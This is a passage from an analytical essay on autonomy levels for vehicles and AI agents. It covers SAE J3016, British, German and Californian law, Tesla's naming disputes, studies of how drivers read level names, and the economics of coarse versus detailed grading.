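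Parliament enacted most of this scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act also gives the user-in-charge immunity, with some exceptions, from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. In June 2025, ministers said they planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

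The word "safely" reintroduces a standard. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?*, another law firm's guide, ministers must issue safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials will need expert judgement and a lot of data to apply that test, but they will do it once per feature, before the car is on sale. Every driver, police officer and insurer can then rely on the answer. In Kaplow's terms, the officials turn a standard into a rule before cases arise.

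An authorisation must also specify details such as how a person engages the feature and where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Each vehicle must have an authorised company responsible for it, and a licensed operator must oversee any journey that has no user-in-charge. Engineers and officials therefore work with something like a short profile, while the person in the seat needs to know only whether the feature is authorised and engaged.

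The line is less sharp at handover. When the car asks the user to take over, immunity lasts for a transition period, after which the user is legally the driver even if they haven't touched the wheel. A UN regulation on lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of 10 seconds. The Law Commissions found no agreed figure in the research and declined to fix one. They expected each company to defend its chosen period in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. So a court will know exactly when responsibility moved, but the length of the transition period may differ from car to car.

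### A threshold that matches no SAE level

The Law Commissions relied heavily on J3016 for concepts such as the dynamic driving task, but they did not tie their test to any of its levels. They chose the term "self-driving", which J3016 discourages, because it had no technical meaning there and they could give it a legal one. They advised against putting "autonomous" into legislation, partly because the word hides how much a driverless car may depend on people in a control room, but Parliament still used "autonomously".

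The Law Commissions' threshold divides Level 3. Two motorway features that need a person to take over at the exit can both be Level 3 under J3016. One relies on that person to notice a burst tyre and steer to the hard shoulder. The other handles the burst tyre itself, gives ample warning before the exit, and stops in its lane with hazard lights flashing if nobody responds. Only the second could pass the British test, because the Law Commissions would not let a feature depend on an inattentive person reacting without a request. They noted that 612 people died in US crashes involving tyre blowouts in 2019, when almost all drivers were supposed to be paying attention.

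They also did not find the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 usable. A Level 4 feature must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, but J3016 allows that condition to be a stop in the car's current path. A Level 3 car may also stop in its path if its user ignores a request to take over. J3016 calls this second kind of stop a "failure mitigation strategy", although it looks the same as the first to the driver behind.

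A more basic mismatch is that a J3016 level describes only design intent. Someone deciding whether to prosecute a driver needs to know whether the car could do what its maker intended, so the British test covers capability as well as intention. The Law Commissions also found that even people in the industry disagreed about what each level covered. Many believed only a Level 5 car could finish a trip without human help, though a Level 4 car can do so within its operational design domain.

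Their argument therefore supports a threshold, but not a six-level scale. It gives no reason to separate Level 1 from Level 2, since the person is driving in both, or Level 4 from Level 5, since the person is driving in neither. The British scheme also distinguishes features that need a user-in-charge from those that don't. With driver assistance, that makes three legal categories, similar to those insurers had already suggested.

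### Laws that come closer to the levels

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions, a phrase that follows the BASt categories rather than SAE's numbers. The person at the wheel may look away but must stay alert, and must take over when the car prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. They remain the legal driver even while the car is steering.

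In the debate in the Bundesrat, the upper house, important road signs and bad weather came up as examples of obvious circumstances. The Law Commissions doubted that someone who wasn't concentrating would notice a road sign, or notice that the car was disobeying it. So a German user has more freedom than a Level 2 driver but less certainty than a British user-in-charge.

Further amendments in 2021 allowed vehicles with no driver. *On the road to autonomous driving* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes them as permitting SAE Level 4 on special routes or within defined areas. The statute describes a vehicle that can perform the driving task without a driver in an approved operating area, under the "technical supervision" of a person who can remotely deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre. "Level 4" is a convenient shorthand for this law, but the statute doesn't use or need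 the number.

California puts the level numbers into its regulations. Under the rules in force in April 2025, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a rewrite, an "autonomous test vehicle" was one that could operate at Level 3, 4 or 5. Its maker needed a permit and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and had to report collisions. To test with nobody inside, the maker had to certify that the vehicle was Level 4 or 5.

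NHTSA also uses levels in its standing order on crash reports. As amended in June 2025, the order covers Level 2 features and automated driving systems, which it defines as Levels 3 to 5. A crash can require a report if the feature or system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report the most serious crashes in both groups within five days. If a crash injures nobody but does more than $1,000 of damage, the company generally includes it in a monthly report if an automated driving system was involved, but usually doesn't have to report it if a Level 2 feature was engaged.

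Level numbers work better in crash reporting than they would in criminal law. An agency with thousands of crash reports needs a quick way to sort them, and a company's mistake in categorizing a minor crash won't send anyone to prison.

None of these laws needs all six levels. The thresholds in NHTSA's order are at Levels 2 and 3, and those in California's rules are at Levels 3 and 4. The German and British thresholds are close to California's. None of these laws treats Level 0 differently from Level 1, or Level 4 differently from Level 5. But the thresholds differ between laws, which is a fair argument for a scale with more levels than any single law needs. Officials who want crash data can start at Level 2, and officials who license empty cars can start at Level 4, without inventing new terms.

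### Remote drivers and remote advisers

Wendling's example of the car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle is a hard test for these legal lines. The car is Level 3 if a person steers it remotely and Level 4 if that person only gives advice.

The text of J3016 is less clear-cut. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a private campus develops a fault and parks itself at the roadside. A remote driver then steers it back to its yard, and it is still Level 4. The difference seems to be that the vehicle had already completed its own fallback, so it didn't need the remote driver to become safe.

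The stuck car's level is debatable. It has stopped, and it could wait there until the other vehicle leaves. If waiting counts as a minimal risk condition, the person with the joystick is only saving time, and the car looks like Level 4. If the company's design relies on that person to complete the fallback, the car is Level 3. The same two minutes of steering could fit either level, and a police officer at the scene couldn't tell which.

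Advice is no easier to classify. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) notes that recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, which the automated system must perform itself at Level 4. But in one of SAE International's own examples of remote assistance, a person looks through the car's cameras, identifies an obstacle as an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The taxonomy leaves this conflict unresolved and assigns such help to Levels 4 and 5.

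An adviser can also cause a crash. The Law Commissions imagine an assistant who mistakes a bag of concrete for an empty one. The assistant never touches the controls but may do more harm than a careful remote driver. Whether someone drives or advises is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are, though it may still show who had the final decision. Developers told the Law Commissions that a car is self-driving only if it judges for itself whether the path a person suggests is safe.

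The Law Commissions first proposed to count a car as self-driving even if someone watched it from a distance, as long as that person didn't steer it. A significant minority of respondents found it odd that a watcher in a control room should make less legal difference than a watcher in the car. Under the final report, a car isn't self-driving if its safety depends on someone watching and stepping in, whether that person is in the car or elsewhere.

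Some vehicles will drive themselves on most of a route and need a remote driver for the rest. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, the company that runs them must explain in its licence application how much it relies on remote driving and how it will do this safely. This is better than assigning a single level to the whole vehicle, because responsibility can depend on what is happening at the time. Germany similarly regulates remote driving separately from autonomous vehicles, under an ordinance in force since December 2025. Both countries need J3016's definition of remote driving, but they can manage without deciding whether a stuck car is Level 3 or Level 4.

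### Companies that stay below the line

Under J3016, manufacturers choose the level themselves, which is a problem once permits and liability depend on it. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in test cars without a California permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because they needed a person to monitor them. The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its testing to Arizona. Tesla later told the same department that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 and therefore not subject to the state's permit rules.

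Uber's claim is weaker than Tesla's. Uber was developing a car meant to work without a driver, so its prototypes belonged above the line by J3016's test of design intent. Tesla was selling a feature that customers had to supervise. A company may have good reasons to design for supervision, and even a very capable feature can need it.

Cost also affects whether a company accepts responsibility for crashes. Suppose 100,000 cars each use a feature for 200 hours a year, and the feature makes one crash-causing error every 100,000 hours. At £50,000 per crash, the resulting 200 crashes would cost the company £10 million a year, or £100 per car. If it tells customers to keep watching the road, most of that cost falls on them and their insurers. The company will accept responsibility only if customers will pay more than £100 a year to be allowed to stop watching.

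Staying below the line isn't always bad for safety. If supervising drivers catch half of the errors, they prevent 100 of the crashes. But they may stop watching because the feature is so good, which is the passivity problem again. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supposed to be supervising it was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the supervisor but not the company.

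The British scheme is better at stopping companies that claim too much than those that claim too little. A company can't give its customers immunity without persuading the authority that its feature works, and separate offences cover misleading advertising. But if it designs a feature for supervision, it doesn't have to apply to the authority, and the driver stays fully responsible. The Law Commissions recognised that the law must make it commercially worthwhile to build a car that is safe without human monitoring, but they couldn't guarantee that it would be worthwhile.

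Defenders of bright lines reply that companies can game standards too. If the law required only a "reasonable" level of automation or supervision, each company would know far more than the regulator about its test results and what improvements would cost. It could exaggerate the costs, hire experts to defend its choices, and settle the cases it expected to lose so that no court ever ruled on them. Drivers would not know whether they could look away. When a company designs a feature to stay on one side of a bright line, anyone can at least see that a feature that steers through a city is labeled Level 2, and question the label.

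This is a good reply to people who would replace the line with a standard, but making the features just below the line safer takes further requirements, on matters the level leaves out. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling compared two Level 2 systems. General Motors' Super Cruise used a camera to monitor the driver's face and switched itself off if the driver stopped paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot had relied on a sensor in the steering wheel, which some owners defeated by hanging a weight on the wheel. A rule for "Level 2" would apply equally to both, so a regulator worried about inattentive drivers would need a separate rule on how cars monitor attention.

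## Levels as a check on marketing claims

Super Cruise and Autopilot are both Level 2 features, but buyers couldn't tell that from the names. Defenders of levels say the scale can also be used to show that a name exaggerates what a product can do, because anyone can compare the name with the public definition of Level 2. The Center for Auto Safety (2019), an American campaign group, did this in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The group wrote that Autopilot "is only capable of SAE Level 2 automation", whatever the name suggested.

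A single number makes it easier to accuse a seller of misnaming a product. With a multi-axis profile, the campaigners would first have had to explain which of several ratings the name contradicted. But protecting buyers also requires that they understand the levels, that sellers can't manipulate them, and that somebody acts when a name is false.

### What drivers make of names and levels

A system's name affects what drivers believe about it. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a 2018 national telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two of five names, picked at random, and judged which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. All five names belonged to Level 2 systems, but the interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or what the systems did.

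In Teoh's research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, according to the IIHS summary *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). No more than 33% thought so for any of Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. Six percent would have taken a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

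About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 15 points is too big to be chance. Autopilot's fame may explain some of the gap, since it had been in the news for years and some respondents were probably judging Tesla rather than the word. Teoh also didn't tell respondents the systems' level, so the survey shows that names can mislead but not that adding "Level 2" would correct the misunderstanding.

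An experiment with invented names avoids the influence of a famous one. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020), Singer and Jenness trained 90 drivers to use one Level 2 system, Cadillac's Super Cruise. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its convenience and capabilities, while the other half learned about it as "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility.

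The AutonoDrive group more often believed that the car would react to a construction worker standing in the road, even though both sets of training materials said the system could not detect such hazards. On a motorway drive of about 31 miles, they kept their hands off the wheel for longer, and more of them took at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched itself off. Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. But if an explicit warning didn't cancel the impression that the rest of the training gave, a small "Level 2" next to a flattering name may not either.

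Drivers who do see the levels often misread them. In July 2018, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, gave 292 drivers a term and definition for each of six kinds of automation. They asked which of four tasks the driver would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. Some drivers saw SAE's wording and others a plainer version. Drivers scored one point for each correct answer, up to four.

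| SAE level and term | Plainer term | Score for plainer term | Compared with SAE's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | 3.05 | Worse |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | 3.52 | Better |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.53 | Better |
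| 4, High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | Worse |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

Seppelt and colleagues put overall understanding at 2.77 out of 4, which is low given that ticking boxes at random would average 2. They also tried three sets of plainer words and compared the best-scoring set with SAE's, but this didn't fix the problem.

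The score of 1.62 is worse than guessing, but the wording of the question may partly explain it. A car that drives itself only on motorways still needs its owner to steer everywhere else, so an owner could sensibly tick "steer". The respondents were also old for a sample of drivers, with an average age of about 62, and most had presumably never used any of these systems.

Some researchers understate how hard it is to establish how many levels people can tell apart. In *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective*, Homans and colleagues (2020) had 247 people rate how automated 20 driving functions were, from 1 to 7. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, sorted the functions into three groups. They concluded that users don't distinguish five or six levels.

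That conclusion goes too far, because the method groups functions whose ratings rise and fall together from one person to the next, even if people consider some more automated than others. Respondents gave a traffic-jam assistant an average rating of 4.51 and a motorway pilot 6.18, yet the method put both in the same group.

*Constructing a mental model of automation levels* (2020) reports a more direct test with a similar result, but with only 25 participants. They sorted cards about driving automation into whatever categories made sense to them, and three emerged: functions that don't control the car, "Assisted to Automated Driving", and cars that need no driver present. The middle category is worrying because it seems to cross the line between Levels 2 and 3, where a person is allowed to stop watching the road.

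People understand their role better when someone explains it to them. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) sent 20 drivers around the San Francisco Bay Area in a Volvo that seemed to offer both a Level 2 and a Level 4 mode. A person hidden in the back did the automated driving. The drivers had heard and read beforehand what each mode required, and all understood that they had to stay alert in Level 2 and could read or text in Level 4.

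Participants were less sure who was in control at Level 2, and some mixed up which traffic conditions each mode was for. The study tested only two modes, far apart on the scale, so it can't show how many levels a driver could tell apart. But it suggests that drivers can learn the most important distinction without learning the scale.

Neighbouring levels are harder to tell apart. In Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), *Mind Over Matter*, 16 drivers near Gothenburg tried a Level 2 and a Level 3 mode with two dashboard displays, one redesigned to make the driver's duties more explicit. Drivers confused the modes whichever display they used, and the researchers blamed ideas the drivers already had. The researchers had set out to show this, and 16 interviews aren't enough to prove it, but the explanation fits the AutonoDrive experiment. Advertising is one source of such ideas.

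Specialists get the levels wrong too. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) argues that a survey by J.D. Power, an MIT consortium and PAVE described the levels so inaccurately that its results meant almost nothing. It attributes part of the problem to SAE's own public chart, which oversimplified Level 3.

Even Brooke and Visnic, the editors at SAE's magazines, told Wendling in an interview that "ADAS" and "ADS" were the same thing. Wendling did not correct them, though "ADAS" means driver assistance and "ADS" means a system at Level 3 or above. When they later asked about the "fallback-ready user" of Super Cruise, Wendling had to explain that Super Cruise doesn't have one because it is a Level 2 feature.

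In defending J3016 as a standard for engineers, Wendling is fair to the committee but concedes the point about buyers. Wendling also expected the levels to appear on the window stickers of new American cars, probably as some kind of icon. But an icon for Level 2 would most need to convey the driver's duty to watch the road, and SAE's designers couldn't draw that.

The scale can help counter false product names even if buyers don't understand it, as long as campaigners and officials do. But buyers then depend on those people to compare a product's name with its level.

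### "Level 2-Plus"

The simplest way for a seller to misuse the scale would be to call a Level 2 feature Level 3, but Wendling warned that a company that did this would risk serious liability. The label "Level 2-Plus" avoids making that claim outright. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces 2024 web pages on which the suppliers ZF and Mobileye promote their assisted-driving systems as "L2+". The number is accurate, since the systems are still Level 2, but the plus suggests something close to Level 3.

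Wendling's answer that there are no in-betweens is right about the driver's duty. But the engineering standard is voluntary, so it can't stop anyone from adding a suffix, and the "Level 2-Plus" label was still in use three years after that interview. Wendling expected rivals to object, but a supplier that sells its own Level 2-Plus system has little reason to complain about a competitor's.

The suppliers also have a real difference to advertise. Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel and others, such as Super Cruise, don't. UN vehicle rules treat hands-off systems as a separate category, but J3016 doesn't, so a company with the better system has no official way to show it. A second rating, such as "hands off, eyes on the road", would inform buyers more honestly than the plus sign in "Level 2+". Suppliers therefore bend the levels partly because the scale is so simple, and a short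 profile of ratings would leave them less room to do so.

Sellers can also leave the number out. Kim and colleagues looked at the owner's manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Autopilot, Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, and found brand names but no levels. Carmakers do cite levels in press releases and advertising, and salespeople can use them to make a car sound more advanced, so the number tends to appear where it might attract a customer. However, the manuals state the driver's duty in words, which is probably clearer than a number.

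None of this proves that the levels make exaggeration worse. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. By the scale's definitions they were wrong, since no Level 3 car was on sale there at the time. The figure depends heavily on what people took "self-driving" to mean, and defenders of a fixed scale would say this ambiguity is why one is needed.

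### California's law and the case against Tesla

California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, passed in 2022, bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a "partial driving automation feature" in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. They must also give each buyer a notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limitations (Public.Law).

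The law uses level numbers to define which features it covers and what kind of vehicle their names must not suggest. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines a partial driving automation feature as Level 2 under the April 2021 edition of J3016. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of existing law defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one at Level 3, 4 or 5. J3016 does not help determine whether a particular name suggests such a vehicle, because that depends on what a reasonable person would believe. For the notice to buyers, the legislators asked for a description rather than a level number.

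California's best-known case on such names concerns older advertising. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December 2025, the department adopted the judge's finding that the names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

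The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in the state for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

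Neither announcement mentions an SAE level or the naming law. The DMV complained that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, then or now. California defines that term by Levels 3 to 5, so the finding probably depends indirectly on the scale.

The level could hardly have decided the case, because the two sides did not disagree about it. Tesla maintained that its features did not make a car autonomous. The dispute was over what customers would believe, and Tesla is still contesting that. It sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the ruling, as heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous. Tesla also objected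 that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

Tesla's point about evidence is reasonable, and surveys like Teoh's are the natural way to provide it. Its point about disclaimers is weaker, because the drivers who trained on AutonoDrive had also read accurate statements of what the system couldn't do, and many still overestimated it.

The levels can still expose an inconsistency. Tesla told the same department that its city-driving feature was Level 2, which is hard to reconcile with a website that describes a design needing no action from the driver. A lawyer might argue that watching the road isn't an action. Anyone who knows the scale can compare the two statements, but few buyers will ever see a company's letters to a regulator.

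Enforcement was also slow. Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had always known about both names and had implicitly approved them, and it claimed a free-speech right to use them. "Autopilot" stayed in Californian advertisements for more than eleven years, although J3016, first published in 2014, provided a public standard for almost the whole period.

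Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court saw no proof that every member of the group had read the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

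A compulsory level on every window sticker would at least show all buyers the same statement. It might not help them in court, though, because the company could point to a correct "Level 2" sticker as proof that it had told them the truth.

### China's limits on advertising

China acted faster. In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after its driver-assistance feature had been steering. The following month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test "combined driver assistance" thoroughly, make the limits of their systems clear, and not exaggerate or advertise falsely. The ministry also approves new models for sale, so companies had good reason to comply before any court ruled. According to InsideEVs' coverage of the Californian case, Tesla was among the companies that lost an argument over names in China.

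"Combined driver assistance" is the Chinese standard's name for Level 2, so officials could take their term for these features from the scale. The prohibition was on exaggeration, which officials could enforce even in a country without levels. As in California, the level identified the product, and a more general rule against misleading people limited how it could be advertised. The ministry's control over approvals probably explains the speed better than anything in the scale.

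### When a higher number looks like a better product

Levels can themselves become a form of marketing, because a shopper who sees a 2 on one car and a 3 on another will probably assume the Level 3 car is better. Suppose the Level 3 feature works only in traffic jams, while the Level 2 feature works at any speed on every motorway in the country. Many commuters would get more use out of the Level 2 feature, despite its lower number.

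People's views of higher levels are more mixed than the objection assumes. In a nationwide American survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that people generally expected higher levels to prevent more crashes of certain kinds, such as those caused by distracted driving. Their concerns also grew with the level, and they distrusted Level 5 most. They seem to read the number as a measure of capability, but they don't always want more capability. Still, a carmaker may find "Level 2-Plus" ideal for a brochure, because it makes a car look more capable than "Level 2" does without making it look driverless.

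Kim and colleagues propose replacing the numbers with four names for the public: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. People would still see an order in the names, but a label like "supervised-plus" would look odd in marketing, and the word "supervised" describes the driver's duty. The proposal draws on a three-hour workshop with seven experts, some of whom stood in for ordinary drivers, and has not been tested on the public. In the survey by Seppelt and colleagues, "Supervised Driving" did no better than "Partial Driving Automation".

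Seppelt and colleagues suggested going further and using only two terms, "driving" and "riding", though they didn't test that pair either. The terms match what a person in the driver's seat most needs to know, which is whether they are driving, and they leave marketers very little room to exaggerate by degrees.

### Overstated autonomy in AI agents

Sellers of AI agents have the same incentive to exaggerate, but there is little sound evidence about how often they do. The clearest example is a criminal case from April 2025, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had promoted the app as an AI that could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. The prosecutors alleged that its true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders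 by hand.

The Nate prosecution shows a weakness in using levels as a yardstick for agents, though one case is little evidence about the rest of the market. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by how much the user is involved, and Nate's users had equally little to do whether a program or a contractor filled in the checkout form. A service with almost no automation could therefore have honestly received a high rating. Catching the alleged fraud required finding out who was doing the work, and a buyer told only the level would have had no reason to ask.

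## When a coarse grade informs better than a detailed one

Any single number leaves things out, as the Nate case showed. By a rough calculation, little is lost when the number grades one property, but a number that combines several properties can lose most of the information a profile would hold.

Defenders of levels can reply that losing detail does no harm if nobody would have acted on it. Economists have shown that a certifier can sometimes inform the public better by publishing less than it knows. Both points are correct, but they support something slightly different from an autonomy level.

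### How much one number loses

Suppose agents are spread evenly along some property from 0 to 1, and a certifier divides that range into five equal bands. The best guess for an agent whose band is known is the band's midpoint. The usual measure of variation is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each band is a fifth as wide as the whole range, so the variance within it is 1/5², or 4%, of the total. Knowing the band therefore accounts for 96% of the variance. In general, k equal bands account for 1 − 1/k² of it, so two bands account for 75%, three for 89% and ten for 99%.

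Few real properties have such an even spread. *Optimal Ratings and Market Outcomes* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2019) gives the equivalent figures for several other distributions, with the boundaries placed where they lose least. Two grades kept between 46% and 77%, and five kept between 84% and 97%. The lowest figures came from a distribution in which a few sellers are far better than the rest. *Optimal Simple Ratings* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2026) reports that five tiers typically capture over 90% of the benefit of full disclosure for a broad class of distributions.

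All of these figures assume that the property has equal steps, but autonomy doesn't. The people who write autonomy scales don't place the boundaries to minimise lost variance either. So the 96% is a best case. If an exact measure of autonomy existed, five well-placed levels would lose little of its variance.

The loss is much larger when one number has to represent several properties. Suppose four properties are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, so their total variance is 4. If they are unrelated, a weighted sum of them can account for at most 1 of that 4, or 25%, whatever the weights. If every pair has a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the best weighted sum accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4, or 70%.

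These limits hold when people estimate each property from the index with a linear rule. A certifier could avoid them by writing AlphaGo's grades of A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1 as the single number 3121, but that number is still a profile of four grades, just without the labels.

An autonomy level usually does worse than the best index, which blends all four properties, because it records only autonomy and leaves people to infer the other three. If autonomy has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, it accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in each, so the level keeps (1 + 3 × 0.36)/4, or 52%, of the total variance.

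| Correlation between every pair | Autonomy alone | Best single index | Best two indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 48% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 93% | 95% |

Adding levels does little to fix this. At a correlation of 0.6, cutting the best index into five even bands reduces the 70% to about 67%. Ten bands would recover 2 points, while a second axis would add 10. So someone who finds a five-level scale too crude should usually ask for another axis before more levels.

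The case for one number depends heavily on how closely the properties it summarizes are correlated. In driving they mostly are, but much less is known about AI agents. Lassiter and Bent note that in a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, the levels of autonomy correlate with the levels of generality. But that seems to describe how two lists of categories correspond, rather than a correlation across many actual agents. Lassiter and Bent also observe that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Ratings of autonomy and capability would then tend to rise together even if the properties themselves did not.

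Feng and colleagues describe a single agent at all five of their levels, which shows that an agent's autonomy need not match its capability, but not how often the two differ. Developers may well give their most capable agents the most freedom. To find out, somebody would have to rate a large sample of agents on every axis, and the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled are far too few.

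Autonomy may not be a single property. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as "a multidimensional and continuous property" that depends on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and where people deploy the system. On that view, an autonomy level combines several factors even before anyone considers efficacy or generality.

### Detail that would not change a decision

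Variance reflects every difference between two systems, including ones nobody would act on. Someone with only a few options can often ignore most of these differences.

Suppose a regulator can allow, inspect or refuse a new agent. If the regulator knew each agent's exact risk on a scale from 0 to 100, it would allow those below 30, inspect those from 30 to 70 and refuse the rest. A three-level scale with boundaries at 30 and 70 would lead to the same decisions. The regulator would inspect agents at 41 and 58 under either scale, even though the second is riskier.

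If the regulator instead uses a scale with five equal bands, the band from 20 to 40 contains some agents it should allow and some it should inspect, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Assuming the agents' risks are evenly spread, whichever response it chooses will be wrong for half of the agents in that band. The band from 60 to 80 has the same problem, so a fifth of all agents get the wrong response. Yet the five bands keep 96% of the variance, while the three levels keep 88%. For this regulator, the position of the boundaries matters more than their number.

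*Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) addresses the general problem. Any choice among a limited number of actions divides a person's possible beliefs into regions, each with one best action. A message that only separates beliefs within one region has no value for that choice.

But a public scale has many users, and their regions differ. An insurer can set a premium at any number of pounds, so it would charge different amounts at 41 and 58. If its losses grow with the square of its error, variance is the right measure for it. A finance director may care less about overall risk than about whether the bank can reverse a payment. Whitmeyer proves that, under a regularity assumption, adding one message always improves a scheme that already makes the best use of its messages, because the longer scheme helps with at least one possible decision and harms none. The proof leaves out the effort of using a longer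 vocabulary. Whitmeyer notes separately that people have to learn each new category, remember it and apply it consistently, even if it seldom comes up.

Even if one official needs only three categories, defenders of a short scale still have to argue that other users would gain too little from a fourth to justify everyone learning it. That may often be true, but it depends on who the users are.

Whitmeyer also finds that the most efficient schemes are hierarchical. They make a broad division first and may then divide some of the resulting categories further, as when an online shop separates children's books from other books and then sorts only the children's books by subject. The theorem concerns beliefs about uncertain facts, so it applies to scales for agents only by analogy, and a plain ladder of levels can satisfy it too. Still, it suggests an option between a ladder and a full profile.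 A certifier could first ask whether an agent's mistakes are easy to undo, and grade its autonomy only if they are not. That scheme would need few labels and would separate the mailbox agent from the money agent.

The imaginary regulator's three levels were also levels of risk. If it had sorted agents by autonomy, it would have had to treat the mailbox agent and the money agent alike. A decision with three outcomes justifies a three-category grade, as long as whoever assigns the grade has looked at everything the decision depends on. That person may need a profile to do this, even if nobody else needs one.

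### Why exact grades can keep firms away

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a coarse grade can leave the public better informed than an exact one, whereas the coarse grades discussed so far have at best done no harm. The paper considers a certifier that wants only to inform buyers but can't force firms to take part, such as a nonprofit that runs an eco-label. A firm with a mediocre product has little reason to pay for a certificate that labels the product mediocre.

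In the simplest example, firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality, and applying for certification takes the same amount of time and trouble, c, for every firm. The certifier measures applicants' quality perfectly and publishes a grade for each. Buyers value a certified firm at the average quality of firms with its grade, and an uncertified firm at the average quality of all uncertified firms. The certifier wants to minimise buyers' expected squared error, which is the variance in quality that its grades leave unexplained.

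Suppose it publishes exact scores. A firm of quality x then gets x − c if it applies. If every firm below x stays out, a firm at x gets x/2 by staying out too. These payoffs are equal when x = 2c, so only firms above 2c apply. Buyers know the quality of those firms exactly and value all the others at c, so the expected squared error is 2c³/3.

Now suppose the certifier announces only whether a firm's quality is above 0.5. Buyers assign a value of 0.75 to firms that pass and 0.25 to all others. Passing is worth 0.5, so every firm above the mark applies as long as c is no more than 0.5. The expected squared error is 1/48, or about 0.021, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without certification.

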